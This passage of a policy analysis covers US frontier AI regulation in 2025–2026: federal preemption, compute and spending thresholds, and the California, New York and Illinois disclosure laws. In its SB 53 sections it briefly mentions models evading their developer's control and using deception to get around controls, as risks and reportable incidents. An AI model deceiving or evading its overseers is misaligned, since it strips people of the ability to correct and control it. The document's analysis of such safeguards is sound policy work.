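Under the third prohibition, the state could not fine the developer in the hospital case described earlier, in which a criminal used a rented model to lock the hospital's records. The hospital might still be able to sue the developer for its own negligence, such as ignoring obvious signs of an attack in a customer's account, because the framework preserves general laws, including negligence law. The developer would argue that paying damages for a customer's crime is also a penalty. Congress would have to decide, and the framework does not specify which outcome the White House wants.

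*The Federal AI Policy Framework*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, reads the clause as freeing developers from all responsibility for what users do, however negligent the developer has been. The clause's wording is narrower, limiting only state penalties for someone else's conduct. But the post is right that the framework would not replace the state liability it removes with federal liability. It also notes that the framework has no transparency requirement for frontier developers, and concludes that the framework's main effect would be to kill California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

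Not all Republicans agreed with the White House. In the same week, Blackburn published a draft bill that would place a duty of care on AI developers and let state officials and private citizens sue them over defective design, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. House Democrats introduced a bill to protect the states' power to regulate AI. Congress had passed none of these proposals by that summer, when attention turned to a new set of bills.

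### "Regulate use, not development"

The slogan for much of this period came from Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), the venture capital firm that had fought SB 1047. *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (Perault, 2025), published a week after Trump's inauguration, set out the firm's case. It compared AI to a hammer, much as IBM's 2023 testimony had used a wrench, and said that Congress had let the internet's basic protocols develop without regulation. It argued that governments should give prosecutors the training and staff to enforce existing law against people who misuse AI, and that rules on development would add costs that large companies can absorb but startups cannot.

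A protocol is a fair comparison for an open-weight model because it is a published standard that nobody operates. The hammer analogy fits less well when a company rents out a model on its own servers, because the company sees every request and can close an account, and a hammer maker can do neither. The claim about startups depends on how legislators write the law, since SB 1047's cost threshold would have excluded nearly all of them.

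A separate argument concerned who should write any rules on development. According to a version published in Lawfare, laboratories do not train a different model for each state, so a state that changes how companies train models changes the product for the whole country. This is a good reason to prefer one federal rule to fifty state rules when a law affects training. The argument is weaker against a duty to publish a safety plan, because one plan can serve every state. It also does not show that Congress should leave development unregulated.

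By December 2025, Andreessen Horowitz no longer opposed every duty on developers. In *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, the firm wanted Congress to take the lead on regulating development and the states to police harmful uses. It supported a federal office to test models for dangerous abilities, including help with weapons and evading human control. It also proposed that developers of the more powerful base models disclose who built the model, its release date, the period its training data covers, its intended uses, its languages and its terms of service. These disclosures would not show the public whether the model could help someone attack a hospital. The firm also said that states should continue to hear tort claims.

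### The answer from the states

State lawmakers from both parties replied that Congress was asking them to stop regulating AI without offering to regulate it itself. On June 3, 2025, 260 lawmakers from all fifty states signed a letter against the moratorium, and the National Association of Attorneys General also opposed it. They pointed to laws on patient protection, artists' rights and consumer transparency that they would lose. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told Tuquero that talk of chaotic state regulation rested on a "caricature". In a May 2025 poll of 1,022 voters, 59 percent opposed the moratorium, though the wording may have favored that answer because one of the poll's two sponsors, Common Sense Media, campaigns for children's safety online.

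Safety groups also objected to the ban's length. Pete Furlong of the Center for Humane Technology argued that a ten-year ban would stop states from dealing with harms nobody had yet thought of. OpenAI was founded around 2015, ten years before the vote. Supporters of the ban could reply that Congress may repeal a moratorium at any time, but Congress would have had to act quickly, and it had not managed to pass a broad AI law.

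Critics of the 2026 framework also doubted that anyone could separate development from use. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI called "AI development" the wrong category for preemption, according to AlterNet's *Trump targets 'wrong villain' as allies fear latest push*. In analyzing a later bill with a similar clause, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* gives the example of a law on how companies offer chatbots to the public. Such a law looks like a rule on use, but if a company can comply only by retraining the model, it starts to look like a rule on development. If legislators adopted this distinction, courts would have to draw the line case by case, as they would have with SB 1047's standard of reasonable care.

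### Why federal policy changed

The 2024 election best explains the actions of the executive branch, because it put opponents of development rules in charge of federal agencies. The Republican platform of July 2024 had promised to repeal Biden's order, and Trump did so within hours of taking office. The House also passed the moratorium on a party-line vote. But some Democrats had doubts about such rules before the election. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and Colorado's governor had doubts about his state's law from the start. Republicans were divided over preemption. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributed the moratorium's collapse partly to opposition from Republican governors and the House Freedom Caucus, a group of the most conservative members.

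These officials' most frequent argument was competition with China. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 model on January 20, 2025, and a week later American technology shares fell sharply as investors realised how capable it was. Within days of the release, Perault's *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership* (2025) cited it as a reason for Congress, rather than the states, to set rules for models. In June Cruz warned that fifty sets of rules would cause America to "lose the AI race to China". DeepSeek's release did not cause the first step, Trump's revocation of Biden's order, because Trump had promised it months before and did it the day R1 appeared. Regulation had not held American companies back while DeepSeek caught up either, because no state or federal law yet limited how they trained models. The release probably made it easier to win support for a policy that Republicans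 had already chosen.

The influence of industry lobbying is harder to assess. Neenan reported that large technology companies had pushed for the moratorium. In February 2025, Andreessen Horowitz asked for the federal government to control development rules and for states to police harmful uses, and the White House proposed something similar thirteen months later. The firm had also sent the administration recommendations for the Action Plan. These similarities do not prove influence, because officials who already agreed with the industry would have written similar proposals. The White House proposal also went further than the firm's public position by omitting both a transparency standard and any explicit protection for tort claims.

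Political spending came too late to explain the events of the first half of 2025. Leading the Future, a political action committee with more than $100 million from backers including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, began operating that August, after the Senate vote. Anthropic later gave $20 million to an opposing group. These sums may have discouraged some legislators from proposing new rules, but the industry failed to win preemption in Congress both before and after Leading the Future began.

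Europe's retreat from its own AI rules probably mattered least. In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw a proposed law on AI liability, and in November it proposed to delay the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses. American critics could then say that even Europe had found its approach too heavy. But the November proposal, the larger retreat, came after Trump revoked Biden's order, the House passed the moratorium and the White House published the Action Plan, so it cannot explain those steps. Pressure from Washington may also have contributed to the proposal. The US Chamber of Commerce cited Europe in support of the moratorium for a different reason. Its senior vice president, Sean Heather, said that Europe would never let its member states regulate AI by themselves, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. But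 Europe avoided a patchwork of national rules by writing a common law, and the moratorium would not have created one.

The absence of a disaster weakened the case for development rules more directly. Supporters had warned in 2023 that the next generation of models might be dangerous, and by early 2025 people had used newer models for two years without a catastrophe. Casado (2024), in *a16z partner Martin Casado*, an article for Fortune, asked policymakers to rely on evidence instead of "existential angst". Two quiet years are weak evidence about rare events, though. If frontier models had a 5 percent chance each year of contributing to a catastrophe, the chance of getting through two years without one would still be about 90 percent:

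0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025

Both people who feared a catastrophe and people who did not should have expected those years to be quiet, so neither group had much reason to change its mind. Politicians, however, respond to visible harm, and the fate of the moratorium fits that pattern. Blackburn objected on behalf of children and artists, whom AI had already harmed, not because of frontier risks. Events in 2026 also support this explanation. After new models showed strong hacking abilities, Trump set up voluntary government access to models before their release, although his party still held the White House and competition with China had not eased.

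## From late 2024: doubts about training compute as a legal threshold

In their 2025 frontier laws, California and New York set the threshold at 10^26 training operations, the figure used in Biden's order and SB 1047. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that no research had found models above this threshold to be especially dangerous. Most supporters of SB 1047 defended the number as a rough way to identify the models that would follow GPT-4. That made sense while developers improved their models mainly by enlarging training runs. In September 2024, the month Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, and much of that model's improvement came from other methods.

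### Computing power spent after training

Before o1 answers a question, it writes out a long series of intermediate steps. Producing a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, a third of what training takes. For a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters, the cost of an answer depends on how many tokens the model writes:

500 tokens: 2 × 10^11 × 500 = 10^14 operations

50,000 tokens: 2 × 10^11 × 50,000 = 10^16 operations

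The longer answer uses 100 times as much computing power and is more likely to be right, but the model's training compute is the same in both cases. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite a lecture in which Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, compared the method to a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency. The comparison cannot hold for every task, because reasoning for longer does not supply facts the model never learned. But the gains were large in mathematics and in programming, a skill hackers need.

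A legislature could also count the computing operations a model uses to produce answers. The same model might then be exempt when one customer buys short answers and regulated when another buys long ones, so a rule on development would depend on how people use the product. An easier option is to require testers to give a model as much computing time per answer as a determined attacker could buy. That makes the test more realistic, but it doesn't help to decide which models need testing.

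### Reinforcement learning and small models

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the developer sets the model problems, lets it attempt each one many times, and adjusts its parameters so that the successful approaches become more likely. When lawmakers first adopted compute thresholds, experts assumed that pretraining took about 99 percent of the operations. By mid-2025, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, industry observers put the share of the later stages at 10 to 20 percent. If pretraining takes 9 × 10^25 operations, that share decides whether the model crosses the threshold:

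Later stages at 1 percent of the total: 9 × 10^25 ÷ 0.99 = 9.1 × 10^25

Later stages at 15 percent of the total: 9 × 10^25 ÷ 0.85 = 1.06 × 10^26

*California SB 53* (2025) addresses this by including reinforcement learning in its count of training compute. But an operation used for reinforcement learning may add far more ability than one used for pretraining, and a simple total gives them equal weight.

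Figures that Anthropic published in December 2026 suggest how much reinforcement learning can add. They compare models by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage, so lower is better. Reinforcement learning doesn't affect it. A Japanese summary, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), lists these values for OpenAI's models, with their scores on an index of overall capability:

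| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 predicted text equally well, yet o1 scored far higher. GPT-4.5 predicted text best of the four models but scored below both o1 and o3. Loss does not measure compute, and the table does not list how many operations each model took, but it does show that o1's advantage over GPT-4o came from something other than better pretraining. The timing of progress across the industry is consistent with this. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90 percent acceleration in the best models' scores to April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

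Small models also improved. OpenAI released o1-mini alongside o1, and it outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics. A few months later o3-mini matched the full-sized o1 in both subjects. Microsoft researchers put o1-mini at about 100 billion parameters, though Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that the figure could be wrong. Assuming 20 trillion training tokens, pretraining would have taken:

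6 × 10^11 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25 operations

That is about an eighth of the legal threshold. More generally, Ball estimated in April 2025 that algorithms were becoming about 400 percent more efficient each year. Taken literally, this means that an ability that first requires 5 × 10^26 operations would require 10^26 a year later and 2 × 10^25 after two years. A model with that ability would then fall below the threshold, even though the ability would be just as dangerous.

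### Deciding which operations to count

Developers increasingly train models on synthetic data, meaning text that another model has written. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters writes 10 trillion tokens, and the developer uses them, with 5 trillion tokens from other sources, to train a model with 100 billion parameters:

Writing the data: 2 × 10^12 × 10^13 = 2 × 10^25 operations

Training the small model: 6 × 10^11 × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 operations

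The small model is below the European threshold of 10^25 operations if only the compute used to train it counts, but well above it if the compute used to generate its training data counts too. A legislature could include that compute, but it would then have to decide how to count it when a developer buys the data from another company or uses the same data to train five models.

Ball and Ramakrishnan list several more problems of this kind. Large training runs often crash and restart from an earlier saved copy, so some computation is repeated. A developer may try an experimental technique that doesn't improve the model. If models learn continuously after release, their compute totals will keep rising until nearly all of them cross any fixed threshold. And a developer might use a regulated model to discover a more efficient design, then use far fewer operations to train an equally capable successor.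 It is hard to say whether the successor should have the same legal status as the first model, particularly if human researchers contributed to the discovery.

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that lawmakers could answer each of these questions. They worry that states would answer them differently, that developers would arrange their training to stay just under the threshold, and that regulators would then spend their time checking compute calculations.

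Counting training compute more accurately would not capture what models can do as a group. A developer can have a hundred copies of a small model divide up a task, with some searching for flaws in a network while others write code to exploit them. The group may accomplish much more than a single copy, but multiplying the training operations by a hundred would be meaningless because all the copies come from one training run. Different models can also be dangerous in combination. In Ball and Ramakrishnan's example, a developer has one model that is a skilled autonomous agent but knows nothing about making biological weapons, and a weaker model that has this knowledge. Testing each model separately could miss what they can do together.

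### Claude models under the threshold

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on December 4, 2026, provided the clearest evidence that the 10^26 figure no longer identified the frontier. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He added that outside estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. According to a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the figure already includes reinforcement learning, so counting more generously would not necessarily bring these models above the threshold.

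A law that applies model by model at 10^26 operations therefore misses most of a year's releases from one of the leading developers. Anthropic may still be covered by such laws, since a single larger model is enough to make a company a frontier developer under SB 53, and one commenter on the forum post guesses that the largest Claude models exceeded the threshold. But SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report only when it releases a model above the threshold, so it could release a smaller model with the same hacking skills without publishing one.

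According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (凤凰网, 2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish drew the same conclusion on the day Kaplan's article appeared. He said that relying on the 10^26 threshold had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside regulation. Since June 2026, Anthropic had recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expected this change to bring in more models from Anthropic than from most competitors, because he believed Anthropic trained more efficiently.

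The lower threshold would cover more of the models that matter in 2026, but the same trend would make it less effective over time. If efficiency improves fivefold a year, a tenfold cut in the threshold offsets about 17 months of progress.

### Compute as a first filter

The best argument for keeping a compute threshold is that a developer can calculate the compute before training begins. The company has to choose the number of parameters and tokens to budget for the run, and multiplying them takes a minute. It can't yet know what the model will be able to do. A law that requires developers to guard the weights during training, or to plan their tests in advance, needs a trigger that can be applied by then.

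A filter also doesn't have to be right about every model. If crossing the threshold only obliges a company to test a model and report the results, then including a harmless model leads to some unnecessary tests. The same mistake is much more burdensome when a law attaches heavier duties, such as licensing. In either case, missing a dangerous model is worse than including a harmless one, which is a reason to set the threshold low and keep the first duties light.

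Critics say that the threshold misses dangerous models and that it will eventually cover too many ordinary ones. Both complaints are sound, but they call for opposite changes. The threshold must fall as training methods improve if it is to catch models at a fixed level of danger, but it must rise as everyone spends more on computing if it is to cover only the leading developers. A regulator who updates the number every year can pursue either goal, but no single number achieves both. SB 1047 tried to limit its reach with a minimum training cost of $100 million. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, American bills often combine a high compute threshold with a test of cost or revenue.

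Other measurements of a model also have faults. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers voluntarily adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, and not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the data but objected that pretraining loss ignores reinforcement learning. According to oaoage, Anthropic also warned that developers could change the measured loss by changing their training methods or the test's format, and that a cap on loss would push them towards reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. Any legal threshold that counted only pretraining would create the same incentive.

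Computing power still matters a great deal to AI research, and Kaplan called it "perhaps the most important resource". But developers use it for experiments, failed runs, synthetic data and internal use of earlier models as well as for the final training run. At the rental price used earlier for SB 1047, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $139 million. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Much of that money went on serving customers, but the run would still have cost less than 2 percent of the total. A company's total spending may therefore be a better indicator of its position at the frontier than the size of any one run.

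### Regulating the company as a whole

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the law to companies that meet the $1 billion research spending test described earlier. The law would then cover those companies' conduct, including matters that have little to do with a particular model's properties.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare drug regulation with bank regulation. The government approves drugs one at a time, which suits a product that takes years to develop and doesn't normally become more dangerous after it ships. A bank offers its services continuously, and a failure inside the bank can make a safe account risky overnight, so many financial rules apply to the institution. They think a frontier developer is more like a bank, because it keeps changing its models after release and a weakness in one system can spread to the others.

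This approach would cover some dangers that rules on models miss. A company might discover a much more efficient training method and guard it so badly that a foreign government steals it. No model has been trained at that point, but that government could use the method to build one. A company might also quietly abolish an internal committee that was supposed to prevent such failures.

The alternative would also spare regulators from deciding how much a model must change to count as new, which they must do if they require a safety report for each new model. Ball notes that developers adjust their models almost weekly, sometimes only to fix a minor fault. Companies would instead report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies they had found, and on how they had looked for them. They would make an extra disclosure before any decision likely to increase their models'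 abilities substantially, whether or not they called the result a new model.

Ball and Ramakrishnan describe duties that could range from simple disclosure to supervision like that of nuclear power plants, with operating licences, constant inspections and security clearances for staff. Between these extremes, a law might require a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or an outside auditor for the riskiest decisions. They say they may disagree with each other about which option is best, but they think some disclosure is justified.

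### Weaknesses of a spending test

A company might divide its research among subsidiaries so that none of them spends $1 billion. Courts and regulators already deal with this tactic in banking, bankruptcy and labour law by treating companies under common control as one. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect it to be even easier to spot in frontier AI, because few companies can plausibly claim to be at the frontier.

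Deciding which spending counts may be harder. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample definition covers work with the "express or foreseeable aim" of producing models with broad, humanlike abilities. A company that trains only chatbots could hardly dispute that its spending counts, but a conglomerate that also develops chips, search engines and driverless cars would have to divide shared costs between research that counts and research that does not. Its accountants would have a reason to assign costs to research that does not count. Ball and Ramakrishnan also mention a simpler option, which is to count only spending on computing.

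They also predict that a spending threshold will need fewer updates than a compute threshold, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models. But those companies' budgets are growing quickly. You reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in all of 2023. Even with salaries added, its spending might have fallen short of $1 billion that year, when it was already a frontier developer. By late 2026 it was spending nearly $40 billion a year, and if the rest of the industry follows, a $1 billion threshold will eventually cover companies far from the frontier. Legislators would have to raise the amount from time to time, though they would at least be adjusting a figure they understand.

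The most serious problem with a spending test, as noted in the hospital example, is that it exempts a small company whose model is just as dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer if dangerous abilities spread widely. They think the leading companies would still need special rules, because the newest dangers would appear there first, and they recommend investing heavily in defending critical infrastructure. California's legislators acknowledged the same gap in the findings of SB 53, where they wrote that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

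### Three developers under four triggers

An example with three hypothetical developers shows how much the choice of trigger matters. Each has a model that would give a criminal serious help in attacking hospital networks.

- A rich American laboratory spends $8 billion a year on research and has $3 billion in revenue. It trained its best model with 4 × 10^25 operations.
- A startup spends $20 million a year and has $5 million in revenue. It took an open-weight model that another company had trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, and used another 10^24 to make it better at finding software flaws.
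- A foreign laboratory spends $600 million a year and has $200 million in revenue. It trained a model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations and published the weights.

The second trigger below adds a $500 million revenue test, as SB 53 does for its main duties.

| Trigger | Rich laboratory | Startup | Foreign laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10^26 operations | Exempt | Depends on whether the original training counts | Covered |
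| Over 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Over $1 billion in research spending | Covered | Exempt | Exempt |
| Dangerous ability found in tests | Covered | Covered | Covered |

The combination of compute and revenue exempts all three. That result depends on the numbers chosen here, and Anthropic's proposed threshold of 10^25 would bring the rich laboratory under both compute tests. The startup's case is harder to fix by changing a number. If the law adds the compute used to train the original model to the startup's own, a student who makes a trivial change to a large open-weight model could become a frontier developer. If it doesn't, the startup has no duties, although it has made the model more dangerous. SB 1047's separate threshold for fine-tuning would also have exempted the startup.

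Two of the triggers formally cover the foreign laboratory, but an American regulator could do little to it unless it had customers or assets in the United States. Officials could download the published model and test it, but by then anyone else could download it too.

Tested capability is the best trigger in the table's example only because the example assumes that someone has run the tests and found the danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a company has a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one would make it subject to regulation. Government testing reduces that problem, and Executive Order 14409 provides for a classified benchmark of what models can do, but officials still need access to the model. Tests also come late, because no one can measure a model's abilities until the developer has at least partly trained it. They are also becoming less reliable in some areas.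 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, an organisation that specialises in such tests, found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research were getting harder to measure.

Some recent proposals combine triggers. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot measure, has several tests of a company's size, including over $500 million a year in AI research spending and over 500 employees working on AI, and a separate test of what its systems can do. The California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) described a measure of this design in which a new state commission would set the capability threshold. SB 27, which a California senator introduced on December 8, 2026, would cover developers that spent over $1 billion on frontier research in the past twelve months and have trained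 at least one model with more than 10^25 operations (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Analyzing SB 27*). Of the three hypothetical developers, it would cover only the rich laboratory.

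## 2025 and 2026: state transparency laws for frontier developers

Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley led the expert group that Newsom set up after vetoing SB 1047. The group published its report on June 17, 2025. By July 2026, California, New York and Illinois all had frontier AI laws that relied mainly on disclosure.

### The case for disclosure first

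In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) took no position on any bill. They argued that rules based on thin evidence may prove useless, but that a state that waits for strong evidence may have no time left to act. They proposed making companies supply the evidence, because developers know far more about their models than officials do and were disclosing little of what they knew. In a 2024 index, the major developers scored an average of 31 percent for openness about how they reduce risks and 15 percent for openness about their models' effects after release.

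Supporters of disclosure expected it to require little extra work, because companies already produce much of the information for their own use. They also expected it to help officials write better rules later and to make a company with poor safety practices stand out from its competitors.

The group drew on the history of the tobacco and oil industries. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy while the company publicly treated such projections as speculative. The group's lesson from this history was to "trust but verify" by using companies' expertise while having outsiders check their claims.

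Its examples of successful regulation, seat belts, building codes and pesticide rules, are less helpful to the case for disclosure because in all three governments told companies what to do. California's building code even sets the maximum height of a stair. But builders had learned what made a stair safe through long trial and error, and in 2025 nobody had comparable knowledge about frontier models. This lack of knowledge is a good reason to start with disclosure, though the reason gets weaker as researchers learn more.

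The group wrote that evidence of models helping novices with weapons had grown since its draft in March, and cited a test in which OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists. It also warned that transparency is often not enough by itself, and recommended outside evaluation, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harmful incidents.

### Who has duties under SB 53

In July 2025 Wiener rewrote a pending bill, SB 53, to follow the group's recommendations, as he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The Senate gave final approval 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed the bill on September 29, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

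The act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

Developers in the lower tier must publish a short report with each new frontier model, with details such as its release date, languages and intended uses. They must also report critical safety incidents, avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risk and follow the whistleblower rules. The heavier duties and the civil penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that concealed an incident would break the law but face no fine under it.

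The revenue test goes against the advice of the expert group. Bommasani and colleagues had cautioned against thresholds based on company size because small companies can build risky models. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups quoted that warning when they objected to the bill, which they wanted to focus on the model's risk (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, 2025). Legislators instead raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to these definitions every year, but only the legislature can adopt them.

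### Frameworks and transparency reports

A large developer must publish a frontier safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company decides that a model's capability is dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased weights. It must also cover risks from models the company uses internally. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days.

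The act prescribes the topics a framework must cover and leaves the content to the company. A developer that promises a particular test before every release violates the act if it skips the test, but almost nothing could violate a promise to "consider appropriate testing". The act therefore gives cautious company lawyers a reason to write vague frameworks.

The framework has to deal only with catastrophic risk, which the act defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of three things:

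- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The second item leaves out attacks that a person directs. If a criminal guided a model step by step through an attack on many hospitals, the damage would arguably not count, however large it was. Like SB 1047, the act excludes harm from information that people could find elsewhere, but its exclusion is narrower because other general-purpose models, even small ones, do not qualify as alternative sources.

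When a large developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role outside parties played in them. It may redact trade secrets and security details if it keeps the unredacted text for five years.

Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the company must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from its internal use of models. The trade groups worried that hackers or foreign governments might steal these summaries. The act requires the office to restrict access to them, but how well they are protected depends on the state's security.

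### Incidents, whistleblowers and fines

Frontier developers have 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Four kinds of event qualify:

- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
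- theft of a model's weights, or unauthorised access or changes to them, that results in death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to produce it

The first three require actual harm. If a foreign government stole a frontier model's weights but had not yet hurt anyone with them, the developer would not have to report the theft. The trade groups complained that a company may not know all the facts within 15 days, but the act lets it amend its report later.

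The strongest whistleblower protection applies only to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk even if their employer has broken no law. If one of them shows that reporting a danger contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Late amendments removed contractors, including outside testers, from the protection.

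Winshell (2025) criticised these changes in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. "Illusion" is too strong, because California already protects any employee who reports illegal conduct, and SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to break its own framework. A salesperson who reports that the company skipped a test promised in its framework is therefore protected, but may not be if they report a danger that the framework doesn't mention.

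Only the attorney general can seek fines, which depend on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million each. The maximum is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest company that could be fined. An earlier draft allowed fines of up to $10 million. The trade groups still thought $1 million was excessive for a paperwork error and asked for 60 days to correct mistakes.

### What California dropped from SB 1047

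SB 53 leaves out SB 1047's duty of reasonable care, its ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, its requirement that developers be able to shut a model down, its annual audit and its penalties for harm. A court could have judged whether a developer was careful enough under SB 1047, but under SB 53 it can decide only whether the developer published and reported what the law requires, told the truth and followed its own commitments.

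The act leaves other laws in place, so victims of a disaster could still sue a developer for negligence. They might use its framework as evidence of what the developer knew.

### New York and Illinois

Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's legislature had already passed a tougher bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, and an amending bill, S.8828, brought it close to California's law. According to CSIS, the final text adopted SB 53's compute and revenue thresholds and dropped the whistleblower protections and mandatory outside evaluation that earlier versions had included.

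Some differences remained. Developers in New York must report incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if life is in imminent danger. Repeat violations can cost $3 million. Large developers must also keep the state informed about their ownership, and New York can issue detailed regulations without new legislation, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains.

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the act stops local governments from regulating AI. Most of the act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the audits begin a year later, the law firm Latham & Watkins reports.

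The auditors will check whether a company complies with the law. They can catch a developer that ignores its framework, but a developer that follows a weak framework will probably pass.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty of reasonable care | Yes | No | No | No |
| Ability to shut models down | Required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
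| Outside audit | Yearly | Optional | Optional | Yearly from 2028 |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours (Future of Privacy Forum) or 15 days (CSIS) |
| Maximum penalty | 10%, then 30%, of the cost of training compute | $1 million | $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million |

### Why some developers accepted these laws

Anthropic, which had given SB 1047 qualified support, endorsed SB 53 more firmly. It told the Assembly committee that the bill relied on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before, and that it would formalise what Anthropic and several competitors already did. Because Anthropic already published a framework, it had little to lose from a law that made its competitors do the same. It also feared that without a law, competition would tempt companies to cut back their safety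 programmes.

In August 2025, OpenAI's head of global affairs wrote to Newsom about state recognition of federal and international safety frameworks (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). The final act partly provides for this by allowing the Office of Emergency Services to accept an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting in place of California's. OpenAI still lobbied against SB 53 that year and publicly supported it only in August 2026 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

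The law had changed more than the companies' general attitude to regulation had. Legislators had removed the open-ended standard of care and the penalties for harm, and the remaining requirements were close to existing practice. Trade groups were less willing to accept the law. Chamber of Progress opposed SB 53 outright, and the California Chamber of Commerce wanted further changes.

### The first year of compliance

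Outsiders cannot easily tell which models SB 53 covers, because developers seldom publish their training compute. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment reported estimates that only a few models exceeded the law's compute threshold, including some from OpenAI and xAI. According to CSIS, by May 2026 Epoch AI was tracking just three such models: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5.

The frameworks that developers had written before SB 53 took effect were mostly vague. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve of them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 percent, Cohere last with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. The vagueness matters more than the low scores, which are unsurprising for a young industry measured against much older ones. SB 53 mainly enforces companies' own commitments, and vague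 wording can make it impossible to tell whether a company has kept them.

xAI's framework illustrates how little the law can settle. It sets numerical thresholds for risk and cites the California act, according to a summary in Longterm Wiki's *xAI*. Numbers are easier to check than general promises, but xAI chose them itself, and the act gives officials no power to reject them as too lax.

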